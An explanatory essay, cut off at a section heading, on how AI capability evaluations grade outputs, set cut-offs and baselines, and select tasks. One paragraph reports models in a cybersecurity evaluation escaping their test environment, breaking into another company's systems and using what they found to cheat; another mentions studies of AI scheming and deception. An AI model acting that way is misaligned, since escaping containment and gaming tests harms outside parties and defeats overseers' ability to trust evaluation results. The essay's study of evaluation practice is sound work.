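# How capability evaluations classify model outputs and decide whether a capability is present

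## The parts of a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something specific, such as write a working program, troubleshoot a laboratory protocol or break into a computer network. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, sort its outputs by whether they indicate the capability, and use the proportion that do to decide whether the model has it. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some only answer in text, while others work as agents, with surrounding software that lets them run commands, read files and continue for many steps without a human.

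Developers and regulators use the verdicts to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies use them to find out whether it can take over a particular job (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). Large developers usually have a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of capability described in words, and lists the duties that begin at each level, such as tighter security or a restricted release.

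Government institutes test models that other people built. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Under an agreement listed by NIST, CAISI will also support evaluation when the federal government buys AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice seeking comments on draft guidance, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the expected readers of evaluation reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be internally sound and reproducible, with results that hold outside the test conditions, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced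 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government bodies.

### From a task to a verdict

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair a fault in an unfamiliar small program from a bug report, and collects 50 tasks, which form the evaluation set. One task contains a short program that adds up working hours from a timesheet, along with a user's complaint that a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 comes out as minus sixteen hours. Each task has a success condition, which defines the outputs that count as positive. In the timesheet task, the repaired program must handle overnight shifts correctly and still do everything else it did before.

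The model works on every task four times. Each run is called an attempt and produces one output, which here is a changed program. In other evaluations, the output may be a single letter, an essay or several hours of actions on a computer. Evaluators repeat each task because a language model's outputs vary, so the same model may repair the timesheet on one attempt and fail on the next. Fifty tasks with four attempts each give 200 outputs.

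A grader then applies the success condition to each output. Graders can be humans, ordinary programs or other AI models. In the example, the grader is a program that runs tests on the repaired code. It marks 60 of the 200 outputs positive and the rest negative, a success rate of 30%.

A rate of 30% means little until the evaluator compares it with a cut-off. The evaluator has set the cut-off at 28%, the rate at which junior programmers working without AI repair the same faults. A reference result like this, from people or another group on the same tasks, is called a baseline. Because 30% is above 28%, the evaluator determines that the capability is present. The other possible determinations are absent and undecided.

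This verdict is provisional, and its margin is thin. The grader marked 60 of the 200 outputs positive, only four more than the 56 that make up 28%. Later steps check whether the tasks fit the claim, whether the model had a fair chance to show what it can do, whether the grades are right, and how much luck affected the result.

Terms vary between organisations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses "trial" for what the example calls an attempt, and "evaluation suite" for what it calls an evaluation set. The International Network also uses "trial", but it calls the collection of tasks an "evaluation". Its guide warns that others use that word for the whole activity and call the collection a benchmark. Carro and colleagues call whoever judges the outputs an evaluator. These differences matter little as long as the reader knows which part of the evaluation a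 number refers to. A "success rate" may be the share of successful attempts at one task, the share of successful attempts across all tasks, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once.

Evaluators also need to define the output carefully, especially for agents. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent that books flights may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message cannot verify that outcome.

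### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it usually does. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the distinction in these terms. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. A model might be able to repair the timesheet program but, by default, ask for more information in response to most bug reports.

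Events in July 2026 involved both capability and propensity. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Breaking in required capability, and doing so when their operators had not intended it reflected the models' propensity. CSIS points out that the two do not always occur together, since an obedient model may help a criminal do serious damage and an unruly one may be too weak to do any.

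A model's capabilities and habits are harder to separate in a test, because the evaluator sees only what the model did. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of risk aversion. A model with almost none acts recklessly, a model with slightly too much fails to act, and both succeed less often than a model somewhere in between. A low score from either would look like a lack of skill. Evaluators try to keep such habits from affecting a capability result through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and a computing budget that bring out the model's best performance. How much elicitation to use depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many bugs the model will fix in an ordinary week should measure something close to ordinary behaviour, while an institute worried about what a determined attacker could get out of the model should use stronger elicitation.

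### Performance on a test and the capability behind it

Even with the best elicitation, the evaluator in the example has observed only 60 positive outputs out of 200, on 50 particular programs, with particular software and a particular time limit. The claim is about unfamiliar small programs in general, nearly all of which are outside the set. The evaluator therefore has to infer the claim from these results, and that inference may be wrong.

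*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates the gap with mathematics. Evaluators can directly measure how many linear algebra textbook questions a system answers correctly. Mathematical reasoning, by contrast, is a construct, an abstract quality that they can measure only indirectly, through indicators such as problem sets and expert assessments. A test has construct validity when it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. A bug-fixing test in which every bug report quotes the faulty line would mostly measure whether the model can edit a line someone else has found.

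*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that agents can excel on a test without having acquired the capability it is meant to measure, and that low accuracy can come from incidental failures rather than a lack of capability. The second point reflects the philosophical distinction between competence and performance, under which a failed performance does not entail that the competence is missing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this distinction to AI models.

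*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most evaluations treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. This criticism is fair for general-purpose models, but the question hardly arose for older, single-purpose systems. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that detects a disease, which is useful to the extent that it finds the disease in patients who have it and does not flag healthy patients.

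### Errors about outputs and errors about models

The disease detector's results fit in one two-by-two table because only one fact is in question, whether the patient has the disease. A capability evaluation needs two tables, one for the grader's judgements about each output and one for the evaluator's later judgement about the model. Either kind of judgement can be a false positive or a false negative.

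An output's true label is whether it shows the capability, as a careful expert would judge after reviewing the full record of the attempt.

| | The output shows the capability | The output does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader marks it positive** | correct grade | false positive |
| **The grader marks it negative** | false negative | correct grade |

The timesheet task can produce both errors. Suppose the model makes the program return eight hours for a shift from 22:00 to 06:00, the only shift the bug report mentions, but leaves every other overnight shift broken. If the grader's tests cover only that shift, the output passes and is a false positive. Or suppose the model fixes the bug properly, but the program now prints "8.0" where the tests require "8". The output fails and is a false negative.

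For the model, the truth is whether it has the capability that the evaluator stated at the outset.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Determination: present** | correct determination | false alarm |
| **Determination: absent** | missed capability | correct determination |

An evaluator who declares the result undecided stays out of this table altogether, and has made neither error.

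An evaluator can check the output table more directly than the model table. In the example, the output table has 200 entries, and the evaluator can recheck each one and count the mistakes. The model table has only one entry, and no record shows whether the model actually has the capability, so the evaluator has to argue for the determination from everything that led to it.

Which error is worse depends on who asked for the evaluation. A company that buys the model to fix its bugs ends up with broken software if the evaluation wrongly finds that the model can fix them. For a government institute that tests whether a model can help build pathogens, missing a capability is far worse than a false alarm. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose anything else, since the purpose affects which tasks they use and how they score and report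 results.

### How accurate grades can lead to a wrong verdict

Correct grades in the first table do not guarantee a correct determination in the second. Suppose an expert rechecks all 200 outputs in the example and finds every grade correct. If most of the 50 programs contain faults that a one-line change repairs, the model may score 30% and still be unable to repair the other faults that the claim covers. The determination that the capability is present is then a false alarm, even though the grades contain no false positives.

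The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the model could not run the programs it was repairing and succeeded in only 20% of attempts. The failures are all real, and the evaluator records the capability as absent, but the same model might have reached 40% with a terminal.

Wrong grades can also leave the determination unchanged. If the grader had passed ten bad repairs and failed ten good ones, the rate would still be 30%. The number of grading errors, which evaluators can estimate and correct for, is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether the determination is right.

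CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data, shows that the two levels can change separately. In late 2025 the team behind it reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had scored 42%. Days later the team revised that figure twice, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The first revision came from changing the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. With Anthropic's Claude Code in place of the team's standard scaffold, the same model scored 78%, before the team had corrected any grades. The team then checked the model's answers by hand and found that the grader had wrongly failed it on 8 tasks, in some cases over tiny differences in decimals. The team also removed one task that nobody could complete any longer because a dataset was no longer online. These changes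 raised the score to 95%.

With a hypothetical cut-off of 70%, the capability would be judged absent at 42% and present at 78%, even though the model, tasks and grader were the same. Better grading would not have changed the first result, since a correction as large as the one the team later made, 17 points, would raise 42% only to 59%. The grading errors also made no difference to the result with Claude Code, because 78% and the corrected score of 95% are both above the cut-off.

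Anthropic presents the rise from 42% to 95% as a single step and mostly discusses the grading bugs and ambiguous tasks, but in the benchmark team's breakdown, 36 of the 53 points came from switching the scaffold to Claude Code. The team is unsure why the switch helped so much. Opus 4.1, an earlier Anthropic model, scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the team's own scaffold, so Claude Code is not better for every model.

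## Stating the capability and fixing the cut-off before testing

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench depended heavily on the scaffold. Any claim about whether the model could reproduce scientific papers had to specify what software it could use and how often it had to succeed. An evaluator who settles these points after seeing the scores can choose them to get the verdict they want. To settle them beforehand, the evaluator has to state what would make the claim true and set a cut-off to compare the result with.

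### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin explain claims of the form "this model is able to do X" using the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A natural test is to show him vases whose origin the testers know and ask him whether each is genuine. Each vase is a query, meaning a chance for Kevin to show the ability, and the success condition is that his verdict matches the known answer. The choice of vases matters because success with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

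The testers also have to fix the background conditions, such as the light in the room, how long Kevin may look and whether he can pick the vases up. For a language model, these include the prompt, the tools and how the software picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. Harding and Sharadin count only the parameters and architecture as the model and treat everything else as background. On that view, the two CORE-Bench scores belong to one model under two sets of conditions. Harding and Sharadin make an exception for especially complex scaffolding, which they would treat as creating a new model.

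A claim about a model can differ from a claim about a product. If a content filter caught every harmful output, the product would lack the harmful capability, but the model inside it would still have it. A claim about users differs from both, since an inexperienced programmer may be able to write malware with help from a model that cannot write it alone.

Harding and Sharadin describe a deliberately naive protocol. The evaluator picks one query, fixes one set of background conditions and runs the model once. The evaluator then concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

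A single success may be luck. A hypothetical model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random, would repair the timesheet program correctly on some run, yet it plainly cannot repair programs. A single failure is also weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail one item because of an unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer. It defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar tasks.

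Adding queries makes the protocol more reliable, but it still tests the model under only one set of conditions, so evaluators can still mistake poor performance for missing competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question. Likewise, a model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. An account of capability therefore has to treat the capability as the same when the methods of eliciting it change.

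These two corrections lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which says that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across many queries. They believe most machine learning practitioners already use this analysis.

### Success by coincidence and the idea of trying

They reject the orthodox analysis because a model can succeed reliably while doing something else. Kevin may identify the forged vases because he has seen them all before and memorised their labels, or because he is sorting by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn. A language model told to output 57 for every question gives the right answer to 23 + 34 without adding.

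This happens in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Researchers traced much of its success to three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples they built to defeat these shortcuts. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset of causes and effects they were using to test causal reasoning.

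Under their own proposal, the conditional analysis, a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They shorten this to saying that the model would succeed if it "tried", but they attach no importance to the word and do not assume that models have intentions.

They define "trying" to do X with a test that varies the input. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The model told to output 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the number changes. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails because its answer can change when only the wording does. A model can pass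 this test and still give wrong answers, since it may be trying to add but doing it badly.

For the timesheet program, the evaluator could plant a different fault and check whether the repair changes, then reword the complaint and check whether the repair stays the same. A model that had memorised the repair would give it even when the fault had changed. The test needs adapting because it requires identical output, and a model can write the same repair in many ways. Comparing what the repaired programs do would be fairer than comparing their text.

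In the full protocol, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards outputs where the model was not trying, and looks for conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. Suppose that 40 of the 140 negative outputs in the bug-fixing example were the same request for more information, regardless of the bug. Discarding them would raise the success rate from 30% (60 of 200) to 37.5% (60 of 160). An evaluator could inflate the success rate by reclassifying failures as non-attempts, so it matters that Harding and Sharadin require the evaluator to register the test for trying in advance. They also warn that a result is less trustworthy when the model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

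According to this analysis, training a model on human preferences usually makes it less likely to try to produce hate speech but doesn't change what would happen if it tried. The same distinction between trying and succeeding applies to prompting methods. Worked examples in the prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it does.

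### Objections to the conditional analysis

If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to do X, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers who study human abilities call this problem the Lehrer-Chisholm objection. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, under which the model must have some action practically available to it that would lead to X if it tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. Kittle (2023), replying to Mandelkern and colleagues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, attributes the objection's force to the structure of analyses based on trying. For evaluators, the case is still hypothetical, because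 suitable prompts and light retraining can bring suppressed behaviour back.

The test for trying causes more trouble in practice. Harding and Sharadin concede that it cannot separate two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves no irrelevant change to try. It is also unclear how much a question must be reworded to differ enough from a memorised copy. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model in such cases.

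Some scientists go further and say that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, puts this rule in terms of probability by saying that, without such a feature, seeing the behaviour should not change one's confidence that the system has the capability. That would be a severe rule for an evaluator whose only evidence is 200 repaired or unrepaired programs.

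Saying that a model "tries" to do something also invites readers to imagine intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of AI "scheming" for describing outputs in the language of beliefs and desires. In one experiment, a model failed to mention that it had been told to write positive comments about a company's research, and the experimenters called this spontaneous deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* counters that the model may not have interpreted the request as unethical. The conditional analysis is less open to this criticism, but only if the evaluator tests which description best predicts the outputs when the input changes.

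### What a higher score means

Harding and Sharadin explain what it takes for a model to have a capability, but not how much of that capability a score of 30% represents. In *Position*, the conference version of *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) ask evaluators to declare a theory of how ability produces test results. They compare five such theories from human testing.

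Nearly all AI evaluations assume classical test theory, usually implicitly. In this theory, φ = θ + ε, where φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Capability is then the average success rate, with every task counting equally.

Item response theory gives each task a difficulty, b, and a parameter, a, for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability θ succeeds at the task with probability σ(aθ − b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two models that each repair 30% of the programs can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different programs.

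Cognitive diagnostic models describe a test-taker by a list of skills instead of a single ability. Repairing a timesheet program, for example, might require finding the fault and writing the fix. An AI with both skills could still make a mistake, and one with neither could guess correctly. Bayesian network models add dependencies between skills. Response time models use how long the test-taker took. For AI, that time mostly reflects hardware, though the amount of computation a reasoning model uses on a task may be more informative.

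Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language tasks, using several wordings of each question. Classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks and had a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. The two skill-based theories disagreed about social reasoning, with markedly higher estimates under the theory in which missing world knowledge could explain poor movie recommendations.

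All five theories treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson consider this a poor description of AI models, whose success shifts systematically with wording, settings and context. They therefore add a term for wording and assume that its effects average out over natural phrasings, whereas the conditional analysis looks for the best conditions. Suppose a model repairs 80% of the programs under one prompt and 20% under each of nine others. The average is 26%, just under the 28% cut-off, while the best prompt gives 80%. The right figure, like the right amount of elicitation, depends on the question the evaluator has to answer.

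Jo and Wilson argue that even a rough benchmark score depends on an assumption about which variation is noise. They are answering the defence that benchmarks are engineering tools, which are useful because they are quick and simple, and need no theory. That defence is reasonable when a developer wants a quick comparison of two versions of a model, but much weaker when the score decides whether the developer may release one.

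### How often the model must succeed

The conditional analysis uses the word "reliably" without specifying a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines two thresholds. A task is out of a model's reach if its chance of success is below a tiny bound ε, and within its capability if the chance is at least δ, which separates dependable solving from lucky guesses. The model sometimes solves tasks that fall between the two. The right δ depends on what the capability is for. Harding and Sharadin note that people may worry about a model if there is any situation in which it produces hate speech. Carro and colleagues observe that the same classification capability differs in importance between healthcare and entertainment recommendations.

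Retrying explains much of the difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, 60 attempts raise that chance to 95%. That may be enough for someone who needs only one working attack and can test each candidate in private.

A company that wants an assistant to repair 20 programs without supervision needs every repair to work. If each repair has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%, and even at 99% it is 82%.

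Repeated attempts do not always help someone cause harm. A failed intrusion may set off an alarm, and a novice who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one gains little from having one good protocol among 60. The evaluator therefore has to know how the harm would happen before choosing a success rate as the cut-off.

### From a decision to a cut-off

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision that the evaluation will inform. The evaluator then describes the threat, identifies the capabilities critical to it and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. In their example, a decision-maker must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed when it might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the results. Only the next year and the decision-maker's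 own jurisdiction matter, so the evaluator doesn't need a nuclear scenario if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

The decision-maker is worried about insiders, specifically developers who work at the infrastructure. Insiders can already program and know something about the network, so a model adds little by helping with either, which rules out several capabilities. Gekker and colleagues look for capabilities that are bottlenecks, address the hardest part of an attack or allow it to happen at scale. They choose lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to more important systems in the same network while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

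For the cut-off, they propose that the system generates code that enables lateral movement and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. This figure is a working assumption that they do not derive. It could mean that one attempt in ten succeeds on every network, or that every attempt succeeds on one network in ten. Retrying helps an insider in the first case, but in the second it doesn't help if their network is among the other nine. The decision was about what developers could do with help, while the cut-off measures what the system produces, so someone still has to argue that a developer could use the code.

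Gekker and colleagues say such a level should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree whether a result exceeds it. The 10% figure would meet the last requirement if the evaluator specified what it is a percentage of.

### Where the number comes from

The 28% cut-off in the bug-fixing example is a baseline from junior programmers. An expert baseline helps show whether a model could take over an expert's work, and a novice baseline helps show whether it can do something novices cannot. For dangerous capabilities, Gekker and colleagues suggest a cut-off above the level of capability that threat actors already have. Using a human baseline as the cut-off assumes that the people made a real effort under conditions comparable to the model's, and that outperforming them matters for the decision.

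A weak baseline sets the cut-off too low. Suppose the junior programmers repaired 28% of the programs with 20 minutes for each, and similar programmers with an hour repaired 40%. A model that repaired 30% would beat the first group but fall well short of the second. A company that used the 28% cut-off would buy a model worse than its own staff, and an institute that used a similarly weak baseline to test for dangerous capabilities could raise a false alarm. Testing only a handful of volunteers can also set the cut-off too low, because they may happen to be unusually weak or have little reason to persist.

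Unequal conditions can also favour people. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay, describes a study by Future House, a company that develops AI for science, in which models were far worse than PhD researchers at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Only the researchers could use tools, which may explain some of the gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that people often receive instructions and practice trials that models do not.

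Human solving times need similar care. Gekker and colleagues discuss cybersecurity challenges rated by how long the first human team took to solve them. Some cryptography challenges take hours because a computer has to try a huge number of keys, even though a person may see the solution quickly.

A cut-off can instead come from the needs of the threat model. To have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent tries, with no penalty for failure, an attacker needs a success rate of about 10% per try. That would be one way to justify the figure for lateral movement. This method ties the cut-off to the harm, but it assumes that the evaluator knows how many tries an attacker gets, the consequences of each failure and how much risk is acceptable, and evidence on these points is often poor.

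In educational testing, the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, uses expert judgement to set a pass mark. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimate the probability that this person would answer each item correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates over all items and judges. Suppose a panel gave a borderline programmer a 45% chance of success on each of 30 of the programs and a 20% chance on each of the other 20. The cut-off would be 35%, and the evaluator would conclude that the model, which scored 30%, lacks the capability.

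This method doesn't require anyone to take the test, but it assumes that the judges picture the same borderline candidate and can estimate difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the capability profiles of AI systems differ significantly from those of humans, so a pass mark based on how hard tasks are for humans may be poorly placed for a model that repairs hard programs and fails easy ones. Running a human baseline on some of the same tasks would at least show whether the judges correctly estimated the difficulty for people.

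### Tests that rule a capability out and tests that rule it in

How hard a test should be also depends on what it is for. Failing a rule-out test is meant to show that a model lacks a capability, so the test should be easy enough for any model with the capability to pass. Passing a rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the capability, so the test should be hard enough that only models with the capability can pass. One test can do both jobs only if every model with the capability passes and every model without it fails.

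Asking a model to point to the faulty line in the timesheet program could help rule the capability out, because a model that cannot find faults is unlikely to repair them. But a model that finds faults may still repair them badly, so only complete repairs of many kinds of unfamiliar programs would support ruling the capability in.

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes this asymmetry in tests of whether AI could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. Failure at any stage of testing is reassuring, but success does little to establish that AI could do this. The UK's AI Safety Institute commissioned questions that people could not easily answer by searching online, and models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question. Passing such a test shows knowledge, but laboratory work also requires adapting and troubleshooting protocols. A model that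 can do that for experts may still not help a layperson who does not know what to ask or how to handle a pipette.

The essay describes a hypothetical gold standard for confirming the capability. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a secure laboratory resembling a garage lab, and perhaps three months. In reply to a reader, the author said that if both groups did well, it would be bad news, but AI would not be making the difference, so safeguards on models would probably do little to reduce the risk. Even this test is therefore better at showing what AI adds than at showing how dangerous the world is.

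*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) observes that safety arguments often assume a model that does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. But results depend heavily on the examples used and on how the evaluator asks, which makes the absence of a capability particularly hard to ensure, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

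Developers partly compensate with a safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing a pass condition that a model would meet before it reached the capability threshold. Developers have measured the gap between the two in months or in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in methods. With a buffer, a failure is stronger evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a pass is weaker evidence that it has reached it, so a buffer suits a rule-out test and weakens a rule-in test. An evaluator who wants to run both kinds of test needs a low cut-off and a high one, and results between them stay undecided.

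### Are cut-offs arbitrary, and do evaluators move them?

OpenAI once planned to treat expert scores of at least 8 out of 10 on written biology tasks as a sign of increased concern. According to *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, the test's designers admitted that they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily and that scores depended heavily on who was judging. The essay raises the same doubt about its own gold standard, since it is unclear whether success by 5% of participants would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

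No method removes this discretion, but evaluators can control when they use it. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about the cut-off during design, because a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over a finished result. Evaluators can also check whether another defensible cut-off would change the verdict. In the bug-fixing example it would, because the capability counts as present with a cut-off of 28% and absent with the panel's cut-off of 35%. A score of 60% would have passed both.

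The complaint about moving cut-offs is that they change once models pass. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes companies replacing old tests with harder ones. In 2024 it warned that models might match experts on every available test by 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. Tests can become outdated quickly. On 101 microbiology questions from the UK institute, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. In a test of attacks on computer memory, Google's Project Zero raised the score from 2% to 71% by using a newer model and better tools.

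It is reasonable to replace a rule-out test once a model passes it, because passing does not show that the model is dangerous. But if every pass leads only to a harder test, no result can trigger the duties in the policy. The essay proposes agreeing in advance on tests hard and realistic enough that passing them would justify burdensome action, then working backwards from those tests.

There is also a case for allowing cut-offs to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that thresholds in audit requirements must be open to revision, citing the computation used in training, an early regulatory measure that turned out to be a poor proxy. It is discussing which systems should face audits, but cut-offs based on test scores can become outdated in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that declines to specify thresholds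 in advance for some capabilities, on the grounds that later evidence may show stricter safeguards are unnecessary, for example because the same capabilities help defenders. This approach acknowledges uncertainty, but it lets the developer set the threshold after seeing the results.

Announcing a revision before testing the next model avoids that problem. If the evaluator in the example learns after the test that the junior programmers were rushed, a new baseline is justified, and the report should give both the original verdict at 28% and the revised one.

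## Choosing and checking the tasks

Even after the cut-off is fixed, the choice of tasks can change the verdict. Most models would score above the 28% cut-off on fifty programs with trivial faults and below it on fifty with obscure ones. Individual tasks can also be defective, either because nobody could solve them or because a model can pass them without the skill being tested.

### Covering the capability

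*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a procedure from educational testing. Designers build a pool of possible tasks and explain how each one provides evidence of the capability. They then select enough tasks to measure every capability of interest, much as a teacher with 100 exam questions might pick 20. The explanations matter because a task can look relevant but provide no evidence of the capability. One stereotyping test included the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most Afghans are Muslim. Both facts are true, so a model that favours the statement is probably not showing a harmful stereotype.

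To build the pool, the evaluator divides the capability into kinds of task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* sorts tasks by the information given to the model, the type of task, the operations needed to reach the answer, and the required form of the answer. In bug-fixing tasks, for example, the bug report may be precise or vague, the program may crash or return a wrong result, the fault may be in one line or several, and the model may have to return the whole program or only the changed lines.

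The form of a model's answer can greatly affect its score. In one of the paper's case studies, further training cut a model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by almost half. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because an error in the training had kept it from learning when to stop. Fixing the error raised the score from 25 to 66 without changing the training data.

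Four features with three values each give 81 combinations, more than a set of 50 tasks can cover. Sahu, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?*. They maintain a test set at Microsoft for agents that customers build on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and their list has about 30 capabilities. They select from questions that customers supply instead of generating every combination, because most combinations would be ones that no customer would build. They add a new question if it fills a gap or tests something better than an existing question does, and they leave out near copies.

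Such a set is good for checking whether an update has broken anything. It would give a poor estimate of how often a model succeeds, because rare combinations get as much space as common ones. To estimate the success rate on unfamiliar small programs in general, an evaluator should sample real bug reports within each kind and keep the kinds in realistic proportions.

Gekker and colleagues also want tasks to overlap. Most tasks contain hidden assumptions about how a model will approach them, so a capable model may fail one for an incidental reason and a weak model may get lucky. If every date-related fault in the set occurred in a program that used the same obscure software library, failures might reflect unfamiliarity with the library rather than difficulty with date faults. Several date faults in otherwise different programs would separate the two explanations, but near copies of one program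 would not, since they would all carry the same assumption.

### How the mix changes the rate

Suppose the model in the bug-fixing example repairs 60% of the easy programs, which have one-line faults, and 10% of the hard ones, which are all the others. If e is the share of easy tasks, the model's success rate is 60% × e + 10% × (1 − e). The same model therefore scores 50% on a set that is 80% easy and 20% on a set that is 20% easy. The 30% in the example would come from 20 easy tasks and 30 hard ones.

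Measuring the junior programmers on the same tasks does not solve the problem. Suppose they repair 40% of the easy programs and 20% of the hard ones.

| Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Model | Junior programmers | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 50% | 36% | present |
| 20 | 30 | 30% | 28% | present |
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 24% | absent |

The model is better than the programmers at easy repairs and worse at hard ones, so which scores higher overall depends on the mix of tasks. The verdict changes when a third of the tasks are easy. Evaluators should therefore set the proportions before testing, based on the claim being tested, and report the success rate for each kind of task as well as the overall rate. A company could use the proportions in its own bug reports. For a dangerous capability, the proportions should match the obstacles an attacker would meet, which may be very different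 from those in a public collection of exercises.

Tasks should also range in difficulty from below the cut-off to above it. If every task is much too hard for the model, it scores zero whether it is close to having the capability or far from it. Gekker and colleagues recommend including some tasks below the dangerous level, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it. A range of difficulties also lets evaluators plot success against difficulty instead of relying on one average. But difficulty ratings can be wrong, because a model may find an easier solution than the one the task's author intended.

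### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the inference from a grade to a capability into two parts. Task validity means that a solver can complete the task if and only if it has the capability. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates success at the task.

A task can lack validity because it has a shortcut or because it is impossible. If the folder with the timesheet program also contains an old backup that handles overnight shifts correctly, the model can copy the backup without finding the fault. An expert who read the full record would notice the copying and mark the output as a false positive. If the tests require the program to deduct unpaid breaks, but nobody has told the model the company's rule on breaks, even an excellent programmer would fail in its place.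 The negative grade is then correct, but it isn't evidence about whether the model has the capability.

Outcome validity concerns the grader. The grader lacked it when it passed the timesheet repair that worked for only one shift and when it failed the correct repair for printing "8.0".

Real tasks only approximate the "if and only if" ideal, because luck plays a part in any attempt and almost every task also requires something else, such as understanding English or operating a terminal. The definition is still useful because evaluators can use it to check each task for ways to pass without the capability and ways to fail despite having it.

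### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

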